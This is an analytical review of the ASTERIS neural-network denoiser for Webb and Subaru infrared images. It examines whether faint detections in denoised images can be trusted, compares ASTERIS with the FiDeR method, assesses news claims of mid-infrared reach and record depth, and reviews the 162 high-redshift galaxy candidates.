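For a ground-based test, the team used MOIRCS, an infrared camera on the 8.2-metre Subaru telescope, with a filter centred at 2.15 micrometres. They ran ASTERIS on eight 3-second exposures, 24 seconds in total, and compared the result with an ordinary stack of exposures totalling 2,088 seconds. The ordinary stack had 87 times the exposure time and should therefore reach about 2.4 magnitudes deeper.

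The network trained on Webb data reduced the noise in the Subaru image but added several false sources. Guo and colleagues attribute these to Subaru's brighter sky and the blurring by the atmosphere. A star in the Subaru images is typically about 0.7 arcseconds wide at half its peak brightness, compared with 0.04 in Webb's F115W images. What the network had learned from Webb's small, sharp sources and dark sky did not apply to the Subaru images.

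The team trained a new network on Subaru images from 2017 and 2024, using the same procedure, and tested it on images from February 2025. This network recovered faint sources with few false detections. One caption in the supplement says this better image also came from the Webb-trained network, but the text makes clear that the caption is wrong. The team recommends training a separate model for each instrument.

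This result is useful but limited. For Subaru, the paper gives only images and a brightness profile of one group of sources, with no counts, completeness or magnitude gain. Astronomers looking for very faint objects would also stack far more than 24 seconds of data. The test shows that ASTERIS can improve a very short Subaru observation, but it does not show whether ASTERIS could find anything new in the 2,088-second one.

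A trained network seems to transfer more easily between sets of images from Webb's camera. The team applied the Webb models to Mega Science, a survey of another galaxy cluster that was not in the training data. Its exposures are shorter, at about 510 seconds each, and five of its 13 filters do not appear in the training data. Guo and colleagues say that the models work there too. But most of the filters have only eight exposures, so the team had no deeper stack for comparison, and the evidence consists of side-by-side images.

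The Star's *Chinese scientists develop AI model to push deep-space exploration* (2026) and Tsinghua University both report that ASTERIS is "compatible with multiple observational platforms" and could become a universal tool for enhancing deep-space data. This is reasonable if "ASTERIS" means the training method, which has worked with two infrared cameras, one in space and one on the ground. But astronomers can't apply one finished network to every telescope's images, because each new instrument needs its own training data and its own deep reference images to check for false sources.

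## Whether a detection in a denoised image can be trusted

A program that processes eight exposures cannot add information about the sky to them. If two different skies happened to produce the same eight exposures, ASTERIS would turn both into the same image. Yet detection software found artificial stars about a magnitude fainter in ASTERIS images than in ordinary stacks of the same exposures. There are three possible explanations:

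- Co-addition wastes information because it ignores patterns in the noise.
- The network adds expectations, learned in training, about what sources and noise usually look like.
- The stack already contains the evidence, and a better search of it would find many of the same stars.

In the first and third cases, the evidence for a new source comes from the exposures themselves, but in the second, part of it comes from images of other objects.

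### The best test for a faint star

A faint star spreads its light over several pixels in the known shape of the PSF. A matched filter uses this shape to decide how much weight each pixel should get. If M is the brightness of a pixel after background subtraction, P is the fraction of a star's light that should land there and σ is the noise per pixel, the filter calculates

S = Σ P·M / σ²

for every possible position of the star.

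Suppose a star adds 4 units to its central pixel and 1 unit to each of the four adjacent pixels, and the noise is 1 unit per pixel. The central pixel gives an S/N of 4. Adding all five pixels equally gives 8/√5, or 3.6, because the outer pixels increase the noise by a larger factor than the signal. Weighting the pixels by the star's shape gives √(4² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²), or 4.5.

*How to coadd images?* (Zackay and Ofek, 2015) derives this filter by comparing how probable the observed pixels are with and without a star. If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) and independent from pixel to pixel, a higher S is always stronger evidence for a star, whatever the star's brightness. By a theorem of Neyman and Pearson, no other test then finds more real stars at the same false-alarm rate. If the noise is not Gaussian, the matched filter is still the best linear test (one that uses a weighted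 sum of pixels), but a nonlinear method such as a neural network may perform better.

The theorem limits how much learned expectations can help in detecting isolated stars. Knowing how common faint stars are helps in choosing a detection threshold, but it does not change which positions are most likely to contain a star. In ideal noise, a network could at best match the filter.

### How much co-addition loses

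The matched filter can also be used to combine exposures. Zackay and Ofek filter each exposure with its own PSF, give more weight to exposures with clearer skies and less noise, and then add them. They simulated sets of 20 images in which star widths varied by up to a factor of four. The S/N was about 5% higher than with one established weighting scheme and about 10% higher than with another. They estimate that ground-based surveys could run up to 25% faster, equivalent to only 0.12 magnitudes of extra depth.

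Webb would gain even less, because it has no atmosphere to contend with and its PSF is nearly the same in every exposure. When the PSF doesn't change, filtering before averaging gives the same result as filtering after. The second part of *How to coadd images?* (Zackay and Ofek 2015) proves that one properly combined image can preserve all the information in the exposures about an unchanging sky. The proof assumes that the noise is uncorrelated, Gaussian and mainly from the background.

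Better co-addition therefore cannot explain a full magnitude, but a better search of the stack might explain part of it. For a star with a Gaussian profile of standard deviation s pixels, a matched filter gives √π·s times the S/N of the brightest pixel alone. At s = 1.5, that is a factor of 2.7, or about one magnitude. The ASTERIS team required eight connected pixels above 0.5σ, which uses more than the brightest pixel but is still far from a matched filter. Source Extractor can filter an image before searching it, but the team does not say which filter, if any, it used.

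The team's closest test to a matched filter was Gaussian smoothing, which ASTERIS outperformed. A Gaussian filter k times as wide as the star keeps only 2k/(k² + 1) of the best possible S/N. The core of a star in the F115W images has a standard deviation of about 0.4 pixels, and the team smoothed with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 1 pixel. By this formula, the filter would lose about a third of the S/N, or 0.4 magnitudes, although the pixels and the PSF's outer parts make real stars wider and the loss smaller. Smoothing also correlates neighbouring pixels, which makes chance groups of eight more common and puts the smoothed image at a disadvantage under the detection rule.

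One result suggests that the baseline is not the whole explanation. Noise2Noise, which works on a single stack, could also learn the shape of a star, but it improved the completeness limit by only 0.1 magnitudes. ASTERIS, which uses separate exposures, did much better, although separate exposures should not help if the noise is Gaussian and uniform. Either the real noise is far from that ideal or the two networks differed in some other important way, such as the 3σ split. Training a single-stack network with the same split and the closest possible loss would help to tell these explanations apart.

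Real noise breaks the theorem's conditions. Stripes and resampling correlate the noise in neighbouring pixels, although a matched filter can allow for that if astronomers measure the correlations. Weak cosmic rays are harder for any linear filter to handle, but a network given the separate exposures can learn to discount them. Galaxies also have no single known shape. An astronomer could try many templates, but each one adds chances for a false alarm. A network that has learned which shapes are common may have an advantage.

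### When a bump of noise looks like a galaxy

In a thought experiment, all faint galaxies look like points of light and are equally bright, at three times the noise in a filtered stack. One position in 1,000 contains a galaxy. At one empty position, the eight exposures happen to read 5.1, 0.2, 3.8, 1.4, 6.9, 2.7, −1.2 and 5.1, in units of the stack's noise. Their average is 3.0, the same as a galaxy would produce.

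The separate readings can't be used to tell a false detection from a real one, because in Gaussian noise, readings with a given average scatter around it in the same way whether or not a galaxy is present. An average of 3 is 90 times as likely at a position with a galaxy as at an empty one, but there are 999 empty positions for every one with a galaxy, so a position with that average has only an 8% probability of containing a galaxy.

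A network trained with squared error should output the average of the possible true values, which is 8% of 3, or about 0.25. The table repeats the calculation for other bumps, and for a network whose prior probability of a galaxy at any position is 1 in 50.

| Height of the bump in the stack | Probability of a galaxy if 1 position in 1,000 has one | Best output | Probability if 1 position in 50 has one | Best output |
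|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.4% | 0.01σ | 8% | 0.25σ |
| 3σ | 8% | 0.25σ | 65% | 1.9σ |
| 4σ | 64% | 1.9σ | 97% | 2.9σ |
| 5σ | 97% | 2.9σ | 99.9% | 3.0σ |

A network trained on a field as sparse as the one it processes almost erases the 3σ bump, while one trained on a much more crowded field keeps nearly two-thirds of the bump's height. ASTERIS was trained partly on GLIMPSE images of a galaxy cluster, where sources are probably more common than in an ordinary field. The network can partly adjust for this difference because its input also includes each pixel's surroundings.

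A denoiser hallucinates when it produces a feature that looks like a source but is not in the sky, and that appears more certain than the exposures justify. The 3σ bump at 1.9σ is an example if it stands out in an otherwise smooth image. Noise also occasionally reaches 5σ in a plain stack, but astronomers can calculate how often these ordinary false detections occur.

Over-smoothing, the opposite of hallucination, occurs when the denoiser removes or weakens a real source. The network that reduces a 3σ noise bump to 0.25σ does the same to a real galaxy that produces identical readings. If the network assigns a lower prior probability to sources, it produces fewer hallucinations but erases more real galaxies.

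The shape of a denoised source is also weak evidence that it is real. A noise bump in the stack may be ragged, but a network that has learned the PSF will tend to turn it into a smooth, round spot. An astronomer could then mistake that roundness for independent evidence that the source is real.

ASTERIS produced false sources in tests with duplicated exposures and with Subaru images. In both cases, the input did not match the conditions under which the network was trained, so these failures do not measure how often it produces false sources on suitable Webb data. On such data, its measured purity was higher than that of co-addition.

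### What 5σ means after denoising

In Gaussian noise, a measurement exceeds 5σ by chance about once in 3.5 million trials. The JADES Origins Field has room for about a million separate measuring circles with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds. On average, 0.3 of them would exceed 5σ by chance, and 1,400 would exceed 3σ.

These rates need not hold after denoising, as the thought experiment shows. With one galaxy per 1,000 positions, the ideal network reduces almost all blank sky to nearly zero. The remaining scatter is only 0.028 times the noise in the stack, so a "5σ" threshold in the new image is 0.14 times the stack's noise. The network's output passes this threshold wherever a noise bump in the stack exceeds 2.8σ. That happens at about one empty position in 390, or roughly 2,600 false detections in a million circles.

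The network adds no new information in this example. A higher bump in the stack is still higher in the output, so both images yield the same sources at an equal false-alarm rate. To restore the original false-alarm rate, an astronomer would have to set the threshold at about 100 times the new scatter. Real galaxies vary in brightness and ASTERIS is not an ideal network, so the effect is probably much smaller in practice. But a gain in 5σ depth alone does not show that more sources are detectable.

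For the Origins Field, Guo and colleagues measured the noise by placing 10,000 circles at random on blank parts of the denoised images. This measures the total error in a circle directly, which is better than estimating it from the scatter of single pixels, because denoising can leave neighbouring pixels correlated. A circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds covers about 20 pixels. If their errors are independent, the total error is 4.5 times that of one pixel, but if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, it is 7.6 times.

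However, 10,000 circles are too few to test for an event that should happen once in 3.5 million. In Gaussian noise, the highest value among them would typically be only about 3.7σ. Before placing the circles, the team also masked every source the software had detected. This is necessary to exclude real galaxies, but it also removes the noise bumps most likely to cause false detections.

The noise may also differ between blank sky and a source. A network can smooth an empty area while preserving most of the random error in a bright spot it treats as real. Error bars based on blank sky would then be too small. The tests give some reason for concern, since ASTERIS made the measured brightness of artificial stars only slightly more precise.

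### FiDeR, a denoiser that needs no training

The assumptions a network has learned are hard to inspect, but those of other denoisers are explicit. Wang and colleagues, at two observatories of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing City University, designed FiDeR (Finite-iteration Deconvolution–Reconvolution Denoising). It assumes that the sky's brightness is never negative, that the telescope has blurred it with a known PSF, and that the noise follows the statistics of photon counts.

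FiDeR first adds the average background back to the image, so that the photon statistics are right. It then sharpens the image with the Richardson–Lucy method. Starting from the observed image y, each step blurs the current estimate x with the PSF, compares the result with y and corrects x:

new x = x · Hᵀ[y / (Hx)].

Here H stands for blurring with the PSF, and Hᵀ spreads the corrections back over the pixels that could have caused the mismatch. In the tests, FiDeR stopped after 200 or 1,000 steps. It also sharpened a noiseless artificial star in the same way, to measure how narrow a star becomes. From this it calculated the blur that would restore the star's original shape, applied it to the whole image and subtracted the background again. Real sources should end up about as wide as before, while noise finer than the PSF is lost.

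In simulations of eight stars and eight galaxies, ASTERIS's typical pixel error was 3.4 times smaller than BM3D's with the fainter of two backgrounds and 2.6 times smaller with the brighter one. But BM3D scored higher on structural similarity with the brighter background, at 0.959 against 0.941.

The advantage was smaller on real Webb data. Wang and colleagues tested the nine NIRCam exposures mentioned earlier and three from MIRI, Webb's mid-infrared instrument, though the MIRI reference included the exposure being tested.

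| Test on Webb data | Error before denoising | BM3D | FiDeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIRCam, core of a bright star (counts) | 35.4 | 35.3 | 16.6 |
| NIRCam, outskirts of the star (counts) | 8.6 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| MIRI, whole image (MJy per steradian) | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| MIRI, around a star (MJy per steradian) | 0.165 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| MIRI, around a galaxy (MJy per steradian) | 0.172 | 0.138 | 0.155 |

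FiDeR changed the MIRI star's total brightness by 0.005%, with a scatter of 0.013% between exposures. A median filter made the star 3.4% fainter.

FiDeR's tests compared it with six other methods (mean and median filters, a local Kalman filter, a Haar wavelet method, non-local means and BM3D), but not with ASTERIS or any other neural network. FiDeR also cleans one exposure at a time, and the tests measured image errors instead of counting faint sources, so the results do not show whether FiDeR or ASTERIS would find more galaxies.

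FiDeR follows explicit rules, but it can still produce false sources. Sharpening can concentrate a bump in the noise, and the final blur then makes it look like a star. In simulations, FiDeR left faint, smooth variations in the background, and Wang and colleagues warn that error estimates must allow for correlations in the remaining noise. They suggest measuring the errors with repeated exposures or simulations of the full process.

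### Checks that would help

An astronomer could test detections by dividing repeated exposures into two separate sets, denoising each set and keeping only the sources that appear in both. If each image contained 1,000 false sources scattered at random over a million positions, only about one would match by chance. The network must not have trained on either set, because it could otherwise reproduce a memorized fluctuation in both. The test would not catch errors that repeat in every exposure. It would also reject the faintest real sources, because each half is 0.38 magnitudes shallower than the full set under the square-root law.

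Astronomers also search inverted images, in which real sources become dark and downward noise fluctuations become bright. If the noise is symmetrical, the number of detections in the inverted image estimates how many false ones the normal image contains. Astronomers must invert the image before denoising it, because a network that has learned that sources are bright may erase dark fluctuations, and inverting its output would then make the false-alarm rate look too low. But inverting the input turns bright galaxies into deep holes that the 3σ split does not remove, so the astronomer would have to mask them.

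Subtracting one exposure from another avoids most of this problem, because the unchanging sky cancels. Dividing the difference by √2 restores the original noise level. The 168 GLIMPSE exposures would make 84 differences, enough for ten separate sets of eight. For one detector, these sets would provide about 960,000 measuring circles containing only noise, apart from residue around bright sources. A true 5σ threshold should produce about 0.3 false detections across all of them. The test would miss false sources caused by fixed errors, because those errors cancel along with the sky. Subtraction would also make any lopsided noise symmetrical.

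Blind injections test the whole process. One person adds artificial galaxies to some of the raw exposures before alignment, and another searches the images without knowing where the galaxies are or how many there are. The test would include alignment errors, which the ASTERIS team's main test left out, and would prevent the searcher from adjusting the settings to match the known answers. Some fields should contain no artificial galaxies, so that the searcher cannot assume every field has one.

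### The case for using denoised images

Guo and colleagues warn that self-supervised methods can create artefacts and miss real objects even when an image looks clean. They criticise the usual practice of judging such methods by overall S/N, and count detections instead. A network that produced many false sources would have low purity, however smooth its images looked. ASTERIS improved both purity and completeness in real telescope noise, and many of its detections in eight exposures also appeared in the 168-exposure stack. These results are much better evidence than a gain in 5σ depth, although they cover only the fields and settings that the team tested.

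Outside coverage has mostly repeated the main result. Sky & Telescope's *AI Reveals New Galaxies in James Webb Space Telescope Images* (3 March 2026) reports that ASTERIS reveals features "a full magnitude fainter than before". The objections from Vaheb and colleagues are not about false sources.

*Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (Hogg and Villar, 2024) argues that it is both. The paper favours machine learning for modelling backgrounds and instrument effects that scientists need to remove but not to understand. Astronomers already rely on infrared detectors without understanding all the physics inside them, provided that they test them. This argument supports using ASTERIS to remove noise, as long as the network does not also alter the sources.

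Hogg and Villar also accept machine learning as a way to propose objects for further study, because a later observation can confirm or reject each one. By this standard, ASTERIS is well suited to choosing targets for a spectrograph, since a false source would waste telescope time but not lead to a false discovery.

They are more critical of combining many machine-learning estimates to describe a population. Each estimate depends partly on the training data, which act as a hidden prior. Suppose a network estimates the brightness of 100 galaxies with a random error of 20% for each, and a shared bias makes the estimates 5% too faint. For one galaxy, the bias is small compared with the random error. Averaging all 100 reduces the random error to 2% but leaves the 5% bias unchanged.

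Hogg and Villar doubt that scientists can generally correct such biases, because there is rarely enough data to measure them. Astronomers are in a better position with ASTERIS, since they can inject as many artificial galaxies as they like and measure how the network changes them. The accuracy of the correction will depend on how closely the artificial galaxies resemble real ones, and nobody yet knows what galaxies look like at the faintest magnitudes.

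## What the claims of mid-infrared reach and the deepest images ever mean

News reports made two claims about ASTERIS that do not appear in the paper. One is that it extends Webb's coverage from visible light to the mid-infrared, which is wrong. The other is that it has produced the deepest images of space ever made, and whether that is true depends on what "deepest" means.

### The wavelength claim

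According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, ASTERIS widens Webb's coverage to a range from visible light (about 500 nanometres) to the mid-infrared (5 micrometres). The Star printed the report, and Tsinghua University posted the same text on its Department of Automation website. CGTN wrote that the model had "extended the telescope's observation range". ARY News' *New Chinese AI model captures deepest ever views of the universe* went a little further, saying it had expanded Webb's reach into the mid-infrared.

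Guo and colleagues used Webb images taken through filters ranging from F070W, centred near 0.7 micrometres, to F480M, centred near 4.8 micrometres. All the Webb images come from NIRCam, which could record these wavelengths before ASTERIS existed. The Subaru filters are all centred between 2.08 and 2.17 micrometres.

None of these images records light at 500 nanometres. The bluest filter, F070W, passes red light down to about 620 nanometres, and the team used it only in the Mega Science test. Webb is also poorly suited to shorter wavelengths because its gold-coated mirrors reflect them less well.

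Hubble has photographed parts of the JADES Origins Field (JOF) at 0.4 to 0.9 micrometres. *Earliest Galaxies in the JADES Origins Field* (Robertson, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) used those images to search for early galaxies, but the ASTERIS team used only the 14 NIRCam filters. Subaru has visible-light cameras, but the ASTERIS paper uses only its infrared camera, MOIRCS. The 500-nanometre figure may come from unpublished tests or be a loose way of saying "visible light".

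The Chinese coverage suggests how the claim of an extension arose. Deng gives 500 nanometres to 5 micrometres as the range over which the team has used ASTERIS on Webb and Subaru together. The Chinese sentence says this range "extends from" visible light to the mid-infrared, meaning only that those are its two ends. In the English version, ASTERIS extends the range. Deng's report appeared three days after Xinhua's, so it was not the source of the error, but both probably drew on the same Chinese statement.

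### Why denoising cannot widen a camera's range

A filter blocks light outside its band before it reaches the detector. The detector registers a photon only if the photon has enough energy to free an electron in the detector material. A photon's energy in electronvolts is 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometres, which gives 0.25 electronvolts at 5 micrometres and 0.16 at 7.7. NIRCam's long-wavelength detectors stop responding a little beyond 5 micrometres, so a photon of 7.7 micrometres leaves no signal in the exposures for a network to recover. A network could still use other galaxies to predict what a galaxy looks like at that wavelength, but the result would not be an observation.

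Webb's mid-infrared instrument, MIRI, works from about 5 to 28 micrometres. The ASTERIS team did not use it, although it has observed the same field. *The JADES Origins Field* (Eisenstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes MIRI images of parts of that field with 43 hours of exposure at 7.7 micrometres. MIRI also has a different type of detector, so ASTERIS would need new training to process its images. Live Science's *James Webb telescope captures one of the deepest-ever views of the universe* shows a deep image that really is mid-infrared, MIRI's view of the Hubble Ultra Deep Field, released in August 2025.

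Calling 5 micrometres "mid-infrared" is defensible. One international standard starts the mid-infrared at 3 micrometres, while Webb astronomers usually put the boundary near 5.

ASTERIS can extend a galaxy's wavelength coverage, but only within NIRCam's range. If noise hides the galaxy in one filter and denoising reveals it, astronomers gain another point on its spectrum, which helps them estimate its redshift.

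### Who claimed the record

The preprint of the ASTERIS paper calls the JOF observations "one of the deepest JWST imaging datasets", which describes the field before denoising. The final *Science* text (Guo) omits that phrase. Neither version says ASTERIS produced the deepest image ever.

The record claim seems to come from the university. Tsinghua University's English press release refers to "what is being called the most profound 'Extreme Deep Field' in human history", without saying who calls it that. Hua, Deng and the February 2026 newsletter of a Tsinghua research centre all use the same Chinese phrase, roughly "the deepest image of galaxies in extreme deep space to date". Xinhua then attributed the claim to the findings in *Science*, giving it an authority it does not have.

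Claims to the deepest image ever are common in astronomy and often come with a qualification. In 2012, UC Santa Cruz's *Hubble produces deepest ever view of the universe* announced the eXtreme Deep Field, which combined ten years of Hubble images. In 2022, EurekAlert!'s *Deepest and sharpest infrared image of the distant universe* carried NASA's announcement of Webb's First Deep Field, a record only among infrared images. The Hubble team made its record image largely by combining existing exposures, so it would be unfair to reject the ASTERIS claim just because the gain comes from processing.

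### How astronomers measure depth

The depth of an image describes how faint an object it can reveal, not how far away the object is. A dim star in the Milky Way can look as faint as a galaxy in the early universe.

The usual measure is the faintest point source that stands 5σ above the noise, where σ is the scatter between small circles of blank sky. If such a circle would contain a fraction f of a star's light, the limit in magnitudes is

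m = 31.4 − 2.5 log₁₀(5σ/f),

with σ in nanojanskys. For the JOF in F115W, Robertson and colleagues found 5σ/f = 2.33 nanojanskys, which gives a depth of 30.48. Dividing by f is called an aperture correction. If the circle holds 70% of a star's light, omitting the correction makes the same image seem 0.39 magnitudes deeper.

Published depths for the GLIMPSE survey show how much such figures can vary. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a paper by Fujimoto, Naidu and colleagues on a candidate galaxy made of first-generation stars, gives 30.2 to 30.5 for the wide filters. *A Glimpse of the New Redshift Frontier Through Abell S1063* (2024) gives 30.6 in every wide filter, *A first GLIMPSE into star clusters populations across cosmic time* (2026) gives 30.6 to 30.9, *A GLIMPSE of the 99%* (2026) gives about 30.8, and *Other red dots* (2026) gives up to 31.

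These papers all use the same survey, and the spread comes partly from differences in measurement and partly from better processing. *A first GLIMPSE into star clusters populations across cosmic time* attributes a 0.3-magnitude gain in depth in every filter to better background subtraction. That is about half of what ASTERIS added in the JOF, achieved without a neural network.

### The JADES Origins Field and its rivals

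ASTERIS improved the JOF's 5σ depth from 30.3–30.8 magnitudes to 30.9–31.6. Guo and colleagues took the earlier figures from a 2025 study by Lily Whitler and colleagues. Robertson and colleagues had already reported a slightly wider range, from 30.28 in F090W to 31.02 in F277W. Compared with that range, ASTERIS gained about 0.6 magnitudes at both ends, if the same filters mark the ends in both cases. That gain is equivalent to tripling the exposure time.

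This gap remained after a later release of the ordinary JOF images. *JADES* (2026), a study of dust around distant galaxies, gives their typical depth as 30.6 magnitudes.

Astronomers can also combine several filters into one image to find fainter objects. Robertson and colleagues did this for the JOF and three other Webb fields, processing all four the same way. One was NGDEEP, a survey near the Hubble Ultra Deep Field. Another consisted of NIRCam images Webb took while MIRI observed the Ultra Deep Field itself.

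| Image | 5σ depth in magnitudes | How the depth was measured |
|---|---|---|
| JOF, single filters | 30.3–31.0 | Robertson and colleagues: circles of 0.1-arcsecond radius, with aperture correction |
| JOF, single filters, with ASTERIS | 30.9–31.6 | Guo and colleagues: same size of circle and a similar correction, on denoised images |
| JOF, seven filters combined | 31.4 | Robertson and colleagues: as for single filters |
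| NGDEEP, three filters combined | 31.6 | Robertson and colleagues: same method |
| NIRCam images taken alongside MIRI, two filters combined | 31.1 | Robertson and colleagues: same method |
| JADES Deep, long-wavelength filters combined | 31.0 | Robertson and colleagues: same method |
| GLIMPSE, single wide filters | 30.2–30.5 | *GLIMPSE*: point source in a circle of 0.1-arcsecond radius |
| GLIMPSE, single filters, improved processing | 30.6–30.9 | *A first GLIMPSE into star clusters populations across cosmic time*: with aperture correction |

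For a point source in a single filter, the record claim holds against every other field in the table. ASTERIS reaches magnitude 31.6, while the best ordinary images reach about 31.0. This comparison assumes that 5σ in a denoised image is equivalent to 5σ in an ordinary one, which is doubtful because denoising can change how often false sources pass the threshold.

The claim to the deepest images ever is weaker for combined images. NGDEEP reached magnitude 31.6 without denoising, the same depth ASTERIS reached in its best single filter. Robertson and colleagues call the JOF "the deepest imaging field observed with JWST", but they measured the NGDEEP stack as 0.17 magnitudes deeper.

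To search for galaxies, the ASTERIS team also combined denoised images from three filters, F277W, F356W and F444W. The combined image is probably deeper than any of the three alone, but the paper doesn't give its depth. Adding 0.6 magnitudes to the depth of the ordinary JOF stack would give about 32.0, deeper than NGDEEP. Such estimates can be too optimistic. The ordinary stack combines seven filters, and their individual depths imply that it should reach 31.8 if their errors are independent, but Robertson and colleagues measured 31.4. One possible reason is that galaxies too faint to detect add light at the same positions in every filter, so combining filters does not average it away.

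The JOF may not be the deepest field the team has denoised. In F115W, the ordinary GLIMPSE image reaches magnitude 30.87, compared with 30.48 for the JOF. If ASTERIS improved both by the same amount, its GLIMPSE image would still be about 0.4 magnitudes deeper in that filter.

### Exposure time and diffuse light

If "deepest" means the longest exposure, ASTERIS does not set a record, because it adds no observing time. Credit for the JOF's long exposures, up to 46 hours per filter, belongs to the astronomers who planned and made the observations.

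Exposure time is also a poor guide to depth. In the JOF, the F277W filter reached 31.02 magnitudes with about 11 hours of exposure from the field's main programme. F182M reached only 30.77 with about 46 hours, partly because its narrower band admits less light. The difference between telescopes is larger still. In a comparison in *Overview of the JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey (JADES)* (2023), a Webb image at 1.5 micrometres that took about 10 hours is deeper and sharper than Hubble's deepest image near 1.6 micrometres, which took about 65 hours.

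Another possible record is for the faintest diffuse light, which astronomers measure in magnitudes per square arcsecond. An image's point-source depth is a poor guide to this limit. Suppose an image has a 5σ point-source depth of 30.5, measured in a circle of 0.1-arcsecond radius that holds 70% of a star's light. For diffuse light filling that circle, the limit is 27.1 magnitudes per square arcsecond. If the errors were independent, averaging over a full square arcsecond would improve the limit to 29.0, and averaging over 100 square arcseconds would improve it to 31.5.

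Over areas that large, however, they rarely are, because small errors in the sky background can extend over the whole region, and averaging does not remove them. ASTERIS made a spiral galaxy and a lensed arc look more like their deep reference images, but the team did not publish a surface-brightness limit, so there is no evidence that ASTERIS set a record for detecting diffuse light.

### Help from a gravitational lens

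GLIMPSE has a better claim to the faintest intrinsic brightness, meaning the brightness a galaxy would have without a gravitational lens in front of it. Its target, the galaxy cluster Abell S1063, magnifies the galaxies behind it. A magnification of μ lets astronomers see sources fainter by

Δm = 2.5 log₁₀ μ,

which is 1.2 magnitudes for μ = 3 and 2.5 magnitudes for μ = 10. An image with an ordinary depth of 30.5 therefore reaches an intrinsic magnitude of 33 where the magnification is 10. This agrees with the figure that Fujimoto and colleagues give for the most highly magnified regions.

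The JOF has no such cluster in front of it. With an ordinary depth of 30.8, GLIMPSE can reveal intrinsically fainter galaxies than ASTERIS can in the JOF wherever the magnification exceeds about 2.1, and in the cluster's core the magnification is at least about 3. *A GLIMPSE of the 99%* calls the survey "intrinsically the deepest observations of the distant Universe ever obtained", and ASTERIS's JOF images do not disprove that claim.

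The lens has drawbacks. Magnification spreads each patch of the distant universe over more of the image, so the survey covers a smaller area. Atek and colleagues put GLIMPSE's effective area at redshift 6 at 4.5 square arcminutes, about half the area of the JOF. Estimates of a galaxy's intrinsic brightness also depend on a model of the cluster's mass, and if the model overestimates the magnification, the galaxy will seem fainter than it is. The lens also doesn't raise the surface brightness of diffuse light, because it increases a galaxy's total brightness and the area of its image by the same factor.

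## The 162 candidate galaxies in the JADES Origins Field

The ASTERIS team searched its denoised images of the JADES Origins Field for galaxies at redshifts of about 9 and above, and listed 162 candidates. The redshifts are photometric: the team estimated them from each candidate's brightness in different filters. Confirming a redshift requires a spectrum, which shows the wavelengths of individual features in the galaxy's light.

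### The Lyman break

Neutral hydrogen filled much of the early universe, and it absorbs ultraviolet light. For a galaxy at these redshifts, it removes nearly everything the galaxy emits at wavelengths shorter than 0.1216 micrometres. The sharp drop in the spectrum is called the Lyman break. The expansion of the universe stretches it to

0.1216 × (1 + z) micrometres,

which is 1.22 micrometres at z = 9, 1.58 at z = 12 and 2.07 at z = 16. The galaxy shows up in filters redder than the break and disappears in bluer ones, so astronomers call it a dropout.

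Guo and colleagues looked for dropouts in three wide filters, F115W, F150W and F200W. A galaxy had to be at least 1.3 magnitudes fainter in the dropout filter than in the next redder wide filter, which makes it at most 30% as bright. F115W passes light from about 1.01 to 1.28 micrometres. If a galaxy is equally bright at all wavelengths beyond the break, the break must be at least 70% of the way through that range to cause this drop. The break reaches that point at a redshift of about 8.9. The same calculation gives 11.9 for F150W and 16.1 for F200W. All three values are close to the boundaries of 9, 12 and 16 that the team uses for its three groups.

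### From detected sources to candidates

The team measured each source's brightness in all 14 filters and applied five rules. The table shows the rules for F115W dropouts and two invented galaxies. Galaxy A has magnitudes of 32.0 in F115W, 30.4 in F150W and 30.3 in F277W. Galaxy B has magnitudes of 31.9, 30.4 and 29.8 in the same filters.

| Rule | Purpose | Galaxy A | Galaxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
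| At least 1.3 magnitudes fainter in F115W than in F150W | Find the break | 1.6, passes | 1.5, passes |
| S/N above 2 in every redder wide filter, and above 5 in more than half of the redder filters, counting F410M | Exclude noise | Passes | Passes |
| No detection in F090W | Exclude galaxies that shine below the break | Passes | Passes |
| Less than 1.0 magnitude fainter in F150W than in F277W | Exclude very red galaxies | 0.1, passes | 0.6, passes |
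| Break larger than that second difference by at least 1.3 magnitudes | Exclude galaxies that fade gradually towards the blue | 1.5, passes | 0.9, fails |

Where a source had an S/N of 1 or less in a filter, the team replaced its flux with the 1σ noise level. If a galaxy is invisible in F115W and its F150W flux is five times the F115W noise, its break is therefore 1.75 magnitudes and it passes. If its F150W flux is only three times that noise, the break is 1.2 magnitudes and it fails, even if it is distant. Denoising lengthens the list partly by lowering the noise in the dropout filter, which lets fainter galaxies pass.

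Next, a program called EAZY compared the measurements with model galaxy spectra at redshifts from 0.01 to 22.5, assigning higher probabilities to redshifts where the models fit better. The team kept F115W dropouts with a probability above 50% of lying at z = 8 or higher. For the other two groups, the limits were z = 11 and z = 15.

This threshold is lenient, since a candidate can pass with almost even odds of being much nearer. The paper's table of candidates does not list their individual probabilities, so readers cannot tell the secure candidates from the marginal ones. In their earlier search of the field, Robertson and colleagues gave each candidate's probability of lying below z = 7. Two of their galaxies also appear in the ASTERIS list, with probabilities of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻²⁴.

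Finally, the team inspected the remaining candidates by eye and removed those contaminated by image artefacts or bright neighbours. A second program, BEAGLE, then calculated the published redshifts and brightnesses. The team restricted it to redshifts above 8, 11 or 15, depending on the candidate's group, so its error ranges don't include the possibility that the galaxy is nearby.

### What the list contains

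The candidates include 125 F115W dropouts, with a median redshift of 9.51, and 33 F150W dropouts, with a median of 12.97. Seven of the F115W dropouts have estimated redshifts slightly below 9. The four F200W dropouts have estimated redshifts of 17.08, 18.42, 18.54 and 21.04.

The total may be 161, because two entries, 40044 and 14642, are probably the same galaxy. They lie 0.04 arcseconds apart, the width of one pixel, and have redshifts of 12.11 and 12.12. Robertson and colleagues had listed this galaxy at z = 12.10. Another two entries, at z = 10.04 and 10.84, are 0.25 arcseconds apart and could be clumps of one galaxy. Such clumps are common at this distance. In *JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey (JADES) Data Release 5*, Hainline, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) found that more than a quarter of their early galaxies looked extended and that many had several bright knots.

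Guo and colleagues say the list is about three times as long as earlier ones and that the two previous searches had not reported 75% of its candidates. These figures imply that the earlier searches found roughly 54 candidates, about 40 of which are on the new list. ASTERIS recovered every galaxy in the field with a confirming spectrum and every candidate that both earlier searches had listed, so probably only one search had found each of the missing candidates. Some of these may have been mistakes that the denoised images exposed, but Guo and colleagues do not discuss them.

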